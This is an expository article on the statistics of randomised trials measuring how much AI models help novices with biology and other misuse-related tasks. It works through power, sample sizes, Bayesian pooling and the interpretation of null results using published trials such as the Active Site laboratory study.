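# Sequential and Bayesian statistics for small, fast trials of AI uplift

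## What an uplift trial measures, and why it is hard to run one quickly

An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI system improves people's success at a task. Researchers recruit participants, give the AI system to a random half of them, leave the other half with the tools they would otherwise have (search engines, textbooks, video sites), and compare how many in each half complete the task. This design, called a randomised controlled trial, comes from medicine, and researchers have since used it to study AI in education, software development and customer service. They also use it to assess the risk of misuse, with tasks that stand in for steps towards a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The size of the uplift on these tasks can influence how a developer releases a model and with what safeguards.

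Uplift trials take months and most are small, while new models appear every few weeks. Two branches of statistics can help. Sequential methods let researchers analyse the data at planned points during a trial and stop once they know enough. Bayesian methods combine the trial's data with earlier evidence.

### The parts of a trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research group Active Site ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind chatbots.) The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. Over eight weeks, they attended 39 four-hour sessions and worked without human guidance on tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its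 genetic sequence.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. The control arm could use the internet, but firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines. The AI arm had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If people had chosen their own arm, the most able or motivated might have gathered in one, and their ability could have been mistaken for an effect of the AI. With random assignment, any difference between the arms at the start is due to chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

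The endpoint is the outcome on which researchers compare the arms. Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) and registered that choice before the participants started. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends a single primary endpoint for every such trial, because researchers with several to choose from will be tempted to report the one that came out best. If an AI system makes no difference and researchers test five independent endpoints, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%.

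Researchers can express uplift as a difference in success rates, a risk ratio or an odds ratio. Suppose 20% of the control arm and 40% of the AI arm complete the task. The difference in success rates is 20 percentage points. The risk ratio, which is the AI arm's rate divided by the control arm's, is 2. The odds ratio compares successes per failure, which are 40 to 60 in the AI arm and 20 to 80 in the control arm, so it is 0.67 divided by 0.25, or about 2.7. A reader who mistakes "2.7 times the odds" for 2.7 times as many successes will overestimate the uplift. The odds ratio and the risk ratio are nearly equal when success is rare, which it is not in this example.

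### Errors, intervals and priors

Suppose the AI system in the imagined trial is useless, and one participant in five would complete the task with or without it. With 64 people in each arm, there could still be 22 successes in the AI arm and 13 in the control arm by chance. That gap would be significant on a standard test, but it would be a false positive. The significance level is the rate of false positives that researchers accept in advance when there is no uplift. At a level of 5%, about one in twenty trials of a useless system ends in a significant result.

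The test produces a P value, which *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines as the probability of a test result at least as extreme as the observed one if every assumption behind the test held, including the assumption of no effect. For 22 successes against 13, the P value is 0.037 on the usual normal approximation, below the 5% threshold. If one of those 22 participants had failed instead, making it 21 against 13, the P value would be 0.055, above the threshold.

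Now suppose the AI system does double the success rate, from 20% to 40%. The average outcome would be about 26 successes against 13, but an unlucky draw could give 21 against 13, and the researchers would report no significant uplift, which would be a false negative. Power is the probability of getting a significant result when uplift of a stated size exists. At 80% power, one trial in five misses an effect of that size. As Greenland and colleagues point out, two identical trials with 80% power will disagree 32% of the time, one significant and the other not, even if both are run properly. The same trial has less power to detect an effect smaller than the one the planners specified.

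A confidence interval is a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. If the imagined trial comes out as hoped, with 26 successes against 13, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 to 36 percentage points, so even a clear success leaves the size of the uplift very uncertain. Over many trials, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. This does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it, a misreading that Greenland and colleagues list as common.

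To make a statement of that sort, researchers need a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believed about the unknown quantity before the trial. Suppose a team gives its earlier experience with a task the same weight as data from 20 people without AI, 6 of whom succeeded. The prior then centres on a success rate of 30%. In the new trial, 13 of the 64 people in the control arm succeed. Together these make 19 successes among 84 people, so the posterior, the distribution updated with the trial data, centres on about 23%. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability, here roughly 14% to 32%. A reader who accepts the prior can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in that range, but a reader who thinks the earlier 20 people were unlike the new ones has no reason to agree.

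### How many people a trial needs

The number of participants follows from four choices: the two success rates that the trial should be able to tell apart, the significance level and the power. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give the standard approximate formula for comparing two proportions. In the version for a one-sided test, the number of people per arm is

n = [ z₁₋α √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₁₋β √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

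where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the control arm and the AI arm, p̄ is their average, α is the significance level and 1 − β is the power. The two z-values come from the normal distribution: 1.645 for a one-sided 5% level and 0.842 for 80% power. The square roots measure how much the arms vary by luck, and the bottom line is the square of the difference that researchers hope to see.

The average of 20% and 40% is 30%. The first term is 1.645 × 0.648 = 1.066 and the second is 0.842 × 0.632 = 0.533. Their sum is 1.599, which squares to 2.556. Dividing by 0.04, the square of the 0.20 difference, gives 63.9, so the trial needs 64 people per arm, or 128 in all. This figure and the others for the imagined trial are illustrative approximations; a team planning a real trial would check them with exact methods or simulation.

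A one-sided test checks only for an increase. Greenland and colleagues consider it appropriate when the practical question is one-sided. Researchers running a misuse trial usually want to know whether the AI system helps and have little interest in proving that it hinders. A two-sided test at the same level would need 82 people per arm, and the one-sided test with power raised to 90% would need 89.

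Hong and colleagues calculated that they needed about 75 people per arm for 90% power, assuming success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. The formula gives the same number with a one-sided 5% test.

| Control arm | AI arm | Difference (points) | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 20 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 64 |
| 60% | 80% | 20 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 64 |
| 20% | 35% | 15 | 1.75 | 2.2 | 109 |
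| 20% | 30% | 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 231 |
| 2% | 4% | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 899 |

*One-sided 5% test, 80% power, normal approximation.*

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed, as Hickey and colleagues note, because the formula squares the difference. Going from 20 points to 10 raises the example from 64 per arm to 231, a factor of 3.6. The factor is below four only because chance variation is smaller at a success rate of 30% than at 40%. If the two rates keep the same midpoint, 25% against 35%, the trial needs 259 per arm, a factor of four.

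The bottom row of the table matters most for misuse trials. An increase from 2% to 4% has the same risk ratio as one from 20% to 40%, but detecting it takes fourteen times as many people. The tasks that worry policymakers tend to be long and difficult, so few novices finish them. A trial that counts only finishers can therefore have too few successes in both arms.

Dropouts raise the required sample size further. In the Active Site trial, 25 of the 153 participants, or 16%, left early or missed too many sessions. The textbook correction, which Hickey and colleagues describe for data missing purely at random, divides the sample by the share expected to stay, which gives 64 ÷ 0.84, or 77 per arm. But Hong and colleagues took the cautious approach of counting dropouts as failures in their main analysis, which requires a still larger sample. If 16% of each arm drops out and is counted as failing,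 success rates of 20% and 40% fall to 16.8% and 33.6%, and the trial needs 82 people per arm.

Kelly and colleagues want P values below 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI. They argue that the field is young and early false positives set bad precedents. In the one-sided example, this threshold requires 122 people per arm. The argument is a good one for research on productivity, but errors have different consequences in a misuse trial, where a false negative lets a dangerous model through with too few safeguards. If a team adopted the stricter threshold but could still recruit only 64 people per arm, its power would drop from 80% to about 46%.

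### Why the results come late

Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site study, described the practical difficulties in a February 2026 post for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it. The Active Site trial ran for eight weeks, during which companies launched four new frontier models. Preparing it took a team of four more than a year, because they had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants. Righetti expects later trials to go faster now that people have learned how to run one.

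The trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti compares this with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two well-known biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a model answers without human participants. He considers skilled staff a tighter constraint than money. He also says that most of the cost was fixed and that it is easy to give participants another model once they are there. This is true of the budget but less so of the statistics, because testing a second model separately in the imagined trial, against the same control arm, takes another 64 people. Splitting the original 128 across three arms instead would cut the power of each comparison to about 65%.

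Fixed costs also limit the savings from a smaller trial. Hong and colleagues randomised all 153 participants in a single batch, so stopping early could have saved some weeks of laboratory work but no recruitment. Stopping early reduces the number of participants only if people enter the trial in stages.

Righetti proposes running in-depth trials perhaps twice a year, and more often over time, rather than before every release. Their results would show how far to trust the benchmark tests that developers can run on each model in between. He adds that release decisions must be reversible to a meaningful degree. If a company keeps a model on its own servers and a later trial finds more uplift than expected, the company can tighten the safeguards, and a few months at a higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The reasoning fails if nobody can roll back the release, the stakes are too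 high, or the wait for the next trial is too long. At the pace of that summer, six months would bring about thirteen new frontier models. For periods when evidence is needed constantly, Righetti suggests in a footnote a "continuous" trial that keeps recruiting new participants as models come out.

Other researchers describe the same difficulty. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 who had run uplift studies or were running them, in biology, cybersecurity, medicine and other fields. Their sample leans towards American academics and includes only one person from an AI company, so it tells little about the trials that developers run in-house. The 16 studies they discussed had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Divided into two equal arms, 110 people would give the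 imagined trial about 75% power to detect a rise from 20% to 40%, and only 33% for a rise from 20% to 30%. (Many of the studies had other kinds of endpoint, so this is a rough guide to their sensitivity.)

Several practitioners had trouble keeping the AI system constant. A provider can change a model, its safety filters or its tools in the middle of a study without announcing it. One interviewee, working on a cybersecurity study, noticed that the same model had begun to refuse far more requests and that the earlier version was no longer available. Paskov and colleagues explain that such a change undermines the comparison if it reaches only some participants. If it reaches everyone at once, the comparison can still be valid, but the result describes a system that changed during the study. In the Active Site trial, for example, the AI arm received GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on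 day 35. The interviewees would most like providers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study. That would make the result easier to interpret, though by the end it might describe a model that the provider had already replaced.

Researchers also cannot simply repeat a trial when the next model arrives. "It's not a static benchmark that you can just re-run," one interviewee told Paskov and colleagues, because each repetition needs a new group of participants. (The extra model that Righetti describes as cheap is one added while the participants are still in the laboratory.) Another interviewee noted that people become more practised with AI every six months, so a second trial would differ from the first even with the same model.

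Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need in three ways. First, they can plan one or more early analyses and stop when the answer is already clear or a significant result has become unlikely. Second, they can use a Bayesian stopping rule, for instance stopping once the posterior probability of a worrying uplift is high enough or low enough. The US drug regulator, the FDA, lists the timing of interim analyses among the uses of Bayesian calculations in its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Third, they can borrow data from trials of earlier models, much as drug researchers borrow external information to make a trial more efficient, a practice that *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) discusses.

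## What published uplift trials found and what they could have detected

Few uplift trials have published results, and most had too few participants, or too few successes, to detect even a doubling of the success rate. The Active Site trial is the largest and longest yet run in a physical laboratory. It recruited enough people to detect the result its planners expected, but far fewer finished than planned.

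### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues calculated their expected result from estimates for each task. Pilot simulations suggested that 53% of the control arm would succeed at cell culture (keeping human cells alive over several generations), 58.5% at molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA into two plasmids) and 42% at virus production (making a harmless virus in the cells). They also assumed that people who succeeded at cell culture would be more likely to succeed at virus production. They used these assumptions to calculate the rates for completing all three tasks, 18.8% and 40.4%, and based their sample size on those rates.

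In the control arm, 5 of 76 people completed all three, compared with 4 of 77 in the AI arm. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62 and a one-sided P value of 0.759. The AI arm's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher.

| Task | Control arm: planned | Control arm: observed | AI arm: planned | AI arm: observed | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
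|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Cell culture went roughly as planned in the control arm, but molecular cloning, where the planners had expected the AI models to help most, did not. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. People in the AI arm first requested materials sooner than those in the control arm, but they were no better at requesting the right ones.

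A low base rate reduces power because the difference between the arms shrinks in proportion to the success rate, while chance variation shrinks only with its square root. The planners hoped that AI would multiply completion by about 2.15. From a base rate of 18.8%, that is a gain of 21.6 percentage points. From the control arm's actual rate of 6.6%, it is a gain of only 7.6 points, to 14.1%. By the formula in the previous section, a trial would need 277 people per arm to detect that gain with 90% power. With Active Site's sample size, the power was about 46%.

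After the trial, Hong and colleagues recalculated its power using the observed control rate. They got 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3, which correspond to completion rates of 12.3% and 17.4% in the AI arm. These figures may be too high. The team had registered an ordinary test of two proportions, but before anyone knew which participants were in which arm, they replaced it with Fisher's exact test, which remains valid when successes are few but is more conservative. A direct calculation with Fisher's test gives a power of about 24% and 59% for the same two effects. With five successes in the control arm, the AI arm would have needed 13 to reach significance, more than two and a half times the control rate.

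So few participants finished that one or two lucky ones can swing the result, as Active Site notes in its own summary of the trial. Two more successes in the AI arm would have moved the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. The trial is therefore weak evidence on whether AI doubles completion, but it is evidence against the very large effect that its planners and outside forecasters had expected.

### Cell culture and partial progress

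The clearest sign of uplift came from cell culture. Among everyone randomised, 69% of the AI arm and 55% of the control arm succeeded (P = 0.059). The difference was significant only among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, where 51 of 64 succeeded in the AI arm and 40 of 64 in the control arm, a risk ratio of 1.28 (1.02–1.63, P = 0.025).

Excluding the others weakens the protection that random assignment gives, because people may drop out of the two arms for different reasons. The exclusions were almost equal here, with 12 people from the control arm and 13 from the AI arm, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons. If the tests were independent and AI made no difference, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 19%.

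A comparison of speed supports the same conclusion without excluding anyone. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI arm succeeded at cell culture an average of six days sooner (95% interval 1.0 to 11.1 days, P = 0.02). This analysis treats the later outcomes of people who left early as unknown, whereas the main analysis counts those people as failures. It was also one of several exploratory comparisons. Together, the results make it likely that the models helped with this one task, but the trial could not measure precisely how much.

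Counting only finishers also discards what the other participants achieved, so Hong and colleagues had registered a milestone for each task, such as keeping cells alive through one round of transfer when the full task required three. The AI arm reached the milestone more often in cell culture (75% versus 65%), molecular cloning (29% versus 24%) and RNA quantification, a task outside the core three (18% versus 9%). In virus production, 13% of each arm reached it. None of these differences was significant.

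The team then divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of them, all except the last step of molecular cloning. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would give, because anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones, so the comparisons largely count the same people again.

An ordinal model avoids this double counting by using one outcome per person and task, the furthest step reached. For each task it has the form

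log odds of reaching step k or beyond = cₖ + θ × AI

where cₖ reflects how hard it is to get as far as step k, AI is 1 for people in the AI arm and 0 for the control arm, and θ is the effect of AI access. The exponential of θ is an odds ratio above 1 if people with AI tend to get further. Across the four tasks, the posterior probability that this odds ratio exceeded 1 ranged from 80.9% to 96.4%. The lower figure is weak evidence: with a vague prior, a useless system would produce a probability that high in about one trial in five.

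The model also assumes that AI multiplies the odds by the same factor at every step. This fits molecular cloning poorly because the AI arm led until the final step and then fell behind. The ordinal results are therefore better evidence that AI helped people start and make progress than that it helped them finish.

### What the pooled estimate means

Because the main comparison had so few successes, Hong and colleagues also fitted Bayesian models to the results of all five tasks, including the warm-up task of using pipettes accurately. This was a post-hoc analysis, one that they had not planned before the trial. The 153 participants and five tasks supply 765 successes and failures. In simplified form, the model they chose is

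log odds that person i succeeds at task j = aⱼ + bⱼ × AIᵢ + sᵢ

where aⱼ reflects how easy task j is, bⱼ is the effect of AI access on that task, and sᵢ is the skill of person i. The skill term is necessary because five results from one person carry less information than five results from different people.

The model is hierarchical because it treats the five effects bⱼ as draws from a common distribution, whose average and spread it estimates from the data. This partial pooling is a compromise between estimating each effect alone, which discards information from the other tasks, and forcing all five to be equal, which ignores real differences between them. The estimate for a task with few successes, such as RNA quantification (10% against 7%), moves strongly towards the average of all the tasks, while the estimate for cell culture stays closer to its own data.

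For completing the three core tasks, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that the ratio exceeds 1. The raw ratio was 0.79, but the model's estimate is above 1 because the AI arm did better at four of the five tasks, and the model uses those results to estimate the effect on the core sequence.

The 1.42 that Hong and colleagues highlight in their abstract answers a different question. To obtain it, they simulated new participants attempting a new task drawn from the same distribution as the five in the trial. The result, 1.42 with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, is the predicted uplift on one typical laboratory task. (The raw interval for the primary endpoint also happens to end at 2.62, so the two are easy to confuse.)

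Uplift on a single task does not carry over directly to a workflow, because completing a workflow requires success at every task. If AI access multiplied the success rate by 1.42 at each of three unrelated tasks, it would multiply the rate of completing all three by about 2.9. The real tasks were strongly related. Multiplying the control arm's three success rates gives about 1%, yet 6.6% completed all three, partly because the same capable people tended to succeed at several tasks and partly because participants had to keep cells alive before they could attempt virus production. The true multiplier for a workflow depends on how its tasks are related, so the upper limit of 2.62 does not cap the uplift on a whole workflow. For the three core tasks, the relevant range is 0.69 to 2.35, which Active Site also gives, rounded, in its summary.

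Both estimates depend on treating the five tasks as examples of one kind of work. Five tasks give little information about how much AI's effect varies between tasks, and the data barely favour pooling the effects. When predicting results left out of the fitting, the pooled model scored −309.0 and the model with separate effects scored −310.8. Hong and colleagues found that their alternative models gave similar pooled estimates but different estimates for individual tasks. The pooled figure is therefore a reasonable summary of this trial but weaker evidence about tasks unlike those in it.

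### Ten people at Los Alamos

The only other laboratory trial with detailed published results is much smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience. Five, chosen at random, had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. Participants had three days to insert a plasmid into *E. coli*, make the bacteria produce proinsulin (a precursor of insulin) and prepare a sample for testing.

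On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the work and one of the five without it. One more person in each group succeeded on a second attempt, after some guidance from an expert, which makes four against two. (The paper gives the control total as three, which does not match its own counts.)

The first-attempt risk ratio is 3, with a rough 95% interval of 0.45 to 20 and a one-sided P value of 0.26 from Fisher's test. Even if the true success rates were 20% and 60%, a trial with five people per arm would find a significant difference only about 14% of the time. The pilot shows that such a study is feasible but gives almost no information about the size of the uplift.

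Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude more broadly that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcome is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail where people get stuck and how they use the AI system. Such records are valuable, but random assignment is designed to deal with differences between people, provided that the trial has enough participants. Their argument is a good one against testing hypotheses on ten participants, but it is less convincing against a trial the size of Active Site's.

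Two of their design recommendations affect statistical power. One is to split the work into segments, so that people can attempt a later segment after failing an earlier one. In the Active Site trial, people who could not keep cells alive never attempted virus production, so the trial produced no data on whether they could do it.

The other is to choose a task that almost nobody can complete without AI. A small trial can then detect a dramatic change. For example, detecting a rise from 2% to 30% with 80% power takes about 21 people per arm. Detecting moderate uplift still takes a large trial. If AI only doubles the rate, the trial needs the 899 people per arm given in the earlier table.

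### Trials with written and computer-based tasks

Most other trials have asked participants for plans or answers rather than laboratory work. Two from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models that developers have long since replaced. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organisation RAND had 36 people work in teams of three to plan hypothetical attacks, using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two AI models. Compared with plans from the internet-only teams, those made with one model scored slightly lower and those made with the other slightly higher, but neither difference was significant. Because each team produced its plan jointly, the effective sample was closer to a dozen than to 36.

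*Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation* (Patwardhan et al.) describes an OpenAI trial that compared access to GPT-4 and the internet with access to the internet alone, in 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the experts and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. With 25 experts in each arm, a one-sided 5% test has 80% power only if the true difference is at least 0.7 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

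A more recent study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found a large effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices across eight sets of computer-based tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI from one task to the next. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, each worked on longer problems in a single condition. The AI condition offered several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

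Zhang and colleagues' headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They label the interval as one for an odds ratio, and they put adjusted accuracy at about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. Those rates give a risk ratio of about 3.5, so 4.16 is best read as an odds ratio. The lower end of the interval is well above 1 by either measure.

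This study detected uplift with fewer people than Active Site partly because the effect was much larger. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, for example, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277. The study also collected many answers from each person. Having the same ten people work in both conditions removes much of the variation due to ability, but further answers from those ten add little information about how other novices would do. The alternation between conditions was also fixed rather than random.

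The tasks also differ. AI models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them, so a participant could gain a lot by passing on the model's answer, which isn't possible in lab work with cells. On one long virology problem, people with AI had no advantage, averaging 0.534 compared with 0.582 for people without it. However, only about 15 people attempted the problem, and both groups had received the key scientific paper, which may have removed much of what the AI could have contributed.

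### Anthropic's trials with experts

Anthropic runs uplift trials before releasing its Claude models and reports the results in the models' system cards. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), one earlier trial gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. With nine people per group, a one-sided 5% test has 80% power only if the true difference is about 1.2 standard deviations or more, which is very large. Small trials like this still influence decisions. Zhang and colleagues note that uplift on such plans contributed to Anthropic's choice of stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

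Anthropic later tested participants with more expertise. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) reported that biologists with doctorates scored about twice as high on average on a virology protocol with the model as with the internet alone. This does not mean that twice as many people would have succeeded in a laboratory, since a protocol can earn many points on a rubric and still contain an error that would ruin the experiment.

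For Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic ran one trial on a virology protocol and another on a catastrophic biology scenario. A third party's notes on the system card, *Section 2*, report an average of 4.3 critical failures per protocol with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. People did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, which could reflect a real difference between the models, a difference between the participants or chance. The notes give averages without intervals, so we can't tell which from them.

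According to *CB Threat Models*, another page of the same notes, no participant in the catastrophic scenario trial produced a plan that expert graders judged both highly uplifted and credibly executable. The participants in these trials were biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise. An endpoint that nobody reaches cannot show whether one group came closer than another, which is an extreme form of the Active Site endpoint's weakness. Counting critical failures can show that difference.

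Since mid-2026, developers' published conclusions have gone further than the published trial results. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it placed the model below its threshold for help with novel weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that most of the risk assessment for that later model depends on red-teaming, in which experts and non-experts probe the model for dangerous help. Red-teaming can reveal a model's errors, but without a control group it does not measure uplift. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using a 2026 model.

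None of the trials in this section appears to have used planned interim looks or a prior built from an earlier trial, either. Hong and colleagues used weakly informative priors, which only keep the estimates within a plausible range. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on one set of questions early because participants had found the questions online, not because of a statistical rule. Anthropic has compared several successive models on a virology protocol, and a later trial could borrow information from a series like that.

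## What a non-significant result does and does not show

Most of the trials described so far ended without a significant difference between the arms. That can happen because the AI system gives little help, or because the trial had too few participants to detect the help it gives. The P value alone doesn't distinguish the two.

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when its P value is above 5%. They argued that the researchers have usually only failed to find evidence of a difference, which is not the same as showing that there is none. One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for variceal bleeding (bleeding from swollen veins). It had only 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. Even if the difference that the researchers cared about existed, they had a 5% chance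 of a significant result. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

Trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack are another example. Only five of 24 trials had shown a significant effect, yet the combined data showed a 22% reduction in mortality. Doctors took a long time to recognize the treatment's value because so many of the results were non-significant.

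In medicine, it is usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is evidence that it works. Altman and Bland doubted that this rule suits threats to public health, where a lack of evidence can become an excuse for doing nothing. One of their examples was the possible transmission of BSE ("mad cow disease") from cows to people. The following March, the British government announced a probable link between BSE and a fatal human disease. The same problem arises in a misuse trial if a team treats "no significant uplift" as "no uplift".

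### How often a null result reassures wrongly

Bayes' rule gives the probability that serious uplift exists after a null (non-significant) result. It requires the prior probability of serious uplift, π, the trial's power to detect it, and the false-positive rate, α:

P(serious uplift | null result) = π(1 − power) ÷ [π(1 − power) + (1 − π)(1 − α)]

Suppose researchers test 1,000 AI systems in separate trials, and half of the systems give serious uplift. At 80% power, the trials miss 100 of those 500. The other 500 systems give no uplift, and with a 5% false-positive rate, 475 of them correctly get a null result. That makes 575 null results, of which 100, or 17%, are for systems that do give serious uplift.

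| Prior probability of serious uplift | After a null result, 36% power | 80% power | 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| 25% | 18% | 7% | 3% |
| 50% | 40% | 17% | 10% |
| 75% | 67% | 39% | 24% |

*Probability that serious uplift exists despite the null result, with a 5% false-positive rate.*

A null result multiplies the odds of serious uplift by (1 − power) ÷ (1 − α). At 90% power this factor is about 0.11, so the result is strong evidence against serious uplift. At 36% power it is 0.67, and the odds fall by only a third. At 5% power it is exactly 1, so the null result in the variceal bleeding trial should not have changed anyone's mind about the difference its planners cared about. The top row of the table shows how a weak trial can seem more reassuring than it is. Someone who starts with a 10% probability of serious uplift ends at 7% after a null result at 36% power,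 which sounds safe, but nearly all of that confidence came from the prior.

The formula assumes that uplift is either zero or exactly the size the team used to calculate power. In the imagined trial, power is 80% for a 20-point increase but only about 37% for a 10-point one. If a 10-point increase would already be serious, a null result lowers a 50% prior to 40%, not to 17%. A team that quotes its power should quote it for the smallest uplift that would worry it. Planners are often tempted to use the uplift they expect, which is usually larger.

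### What to read instead of the P value

The formula treats all null results from a trial alike. In the imagined trial, 13 successes against 13 and 21 against 13 are both non-significant, though the second is much less reassuring. Altman and Bland advised readers to look for the size of an association and its confidence interval rather than just a P value. For a misuse trial, the important part of that interval is its upper limit, the largest uplift that still fits the data reasonably well. With n people per arm and observed success rates p₁ and p₂ in the control and AI arms, the approximate one-sided 95% upper limit is

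(p₂ − p₁) + 1.645 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

| Successes, AI arm against control arm (64 people each) | Observed difference (points) | One-sided P value | Upper limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 against 13 | 0 | 0.50 | 11.7 |
| 16 against 13 | 4.7 | 0.26 | 16.8 |
| 18 against 13 | 7.8 | 0.15 | 20.2 |
| 21 against 13 | 12.5 | 0.055 | 25.2 |

None of these results is significant. Only the first two rule out an uplift of 20 points, and even a tie is compatible with an uplift of more than 11 points.

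The upper limit is useful even when nobody succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the probability that all n participants fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, or 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For ten people it is 26%, so even if all ten people with AI fail, the true success rate with AI could still be about one in four. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the shortcut 3/n, but only for samples of more than 30. They credit it to the statistician Hanley and wrote it for surgeons who report no complications. With 64 people the shortcut gives 4.7%, and the exact answer is 4.6%.

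An upper limit is a poor substitute for an estimate, however. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper 95% bounds as cautious estimates may backfire in later calculations. For instance, if nobody in either arm succeeds, an analyst who enters the upper bound of 26% as the control arm's rate will make any later success rate with AI look less alarming. It recommends using the whole posterior distribution instead, with a prior that carries the available information. The choice of prior matters a great deal. After no successes in ten, a uniform prior gives an average success rate of 8.3%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common "noninformative" choice, gives 4.5%.

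Researchers sometimes try to interpret a null result by calculating the trial's power after it has ended, on the assumption that the observed effect is the true one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show that this "observed power" adds nothing to the P value, because each can be calculated from the other. For a one-sided 5% test based on the normal distribution,

observed power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − z)

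where z is the observed test statistic, which also determines the P value, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A P value of exactly 0.05 always gives an observed power of 50%, whatever the trial.

Observed power can also lead to the wrong conclusion. It is about 48% for the result of 21 against 13 and 16% for 16 against 13. The result of 21 against 13 is weaker evidence that the AI system is useless, because it comes closer to showing uplift. But someone who believes that a null result is more convincing when observed power is high would take it as the stronger evidence. Hoenig and Heisey call this the "power approach paradox".

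Hoenig and Heisey also criticize calculating power after a trial for an effect that somebody considers important. In one example, the estimate is 2 with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 4.01. The interval includes 4, so the data don't rule out a true effect of that size, but a reader might dismiss it because the test had a 97% chance of detecting it. They argue that once researchers have the interval, power calculations give them no further insight into the result.

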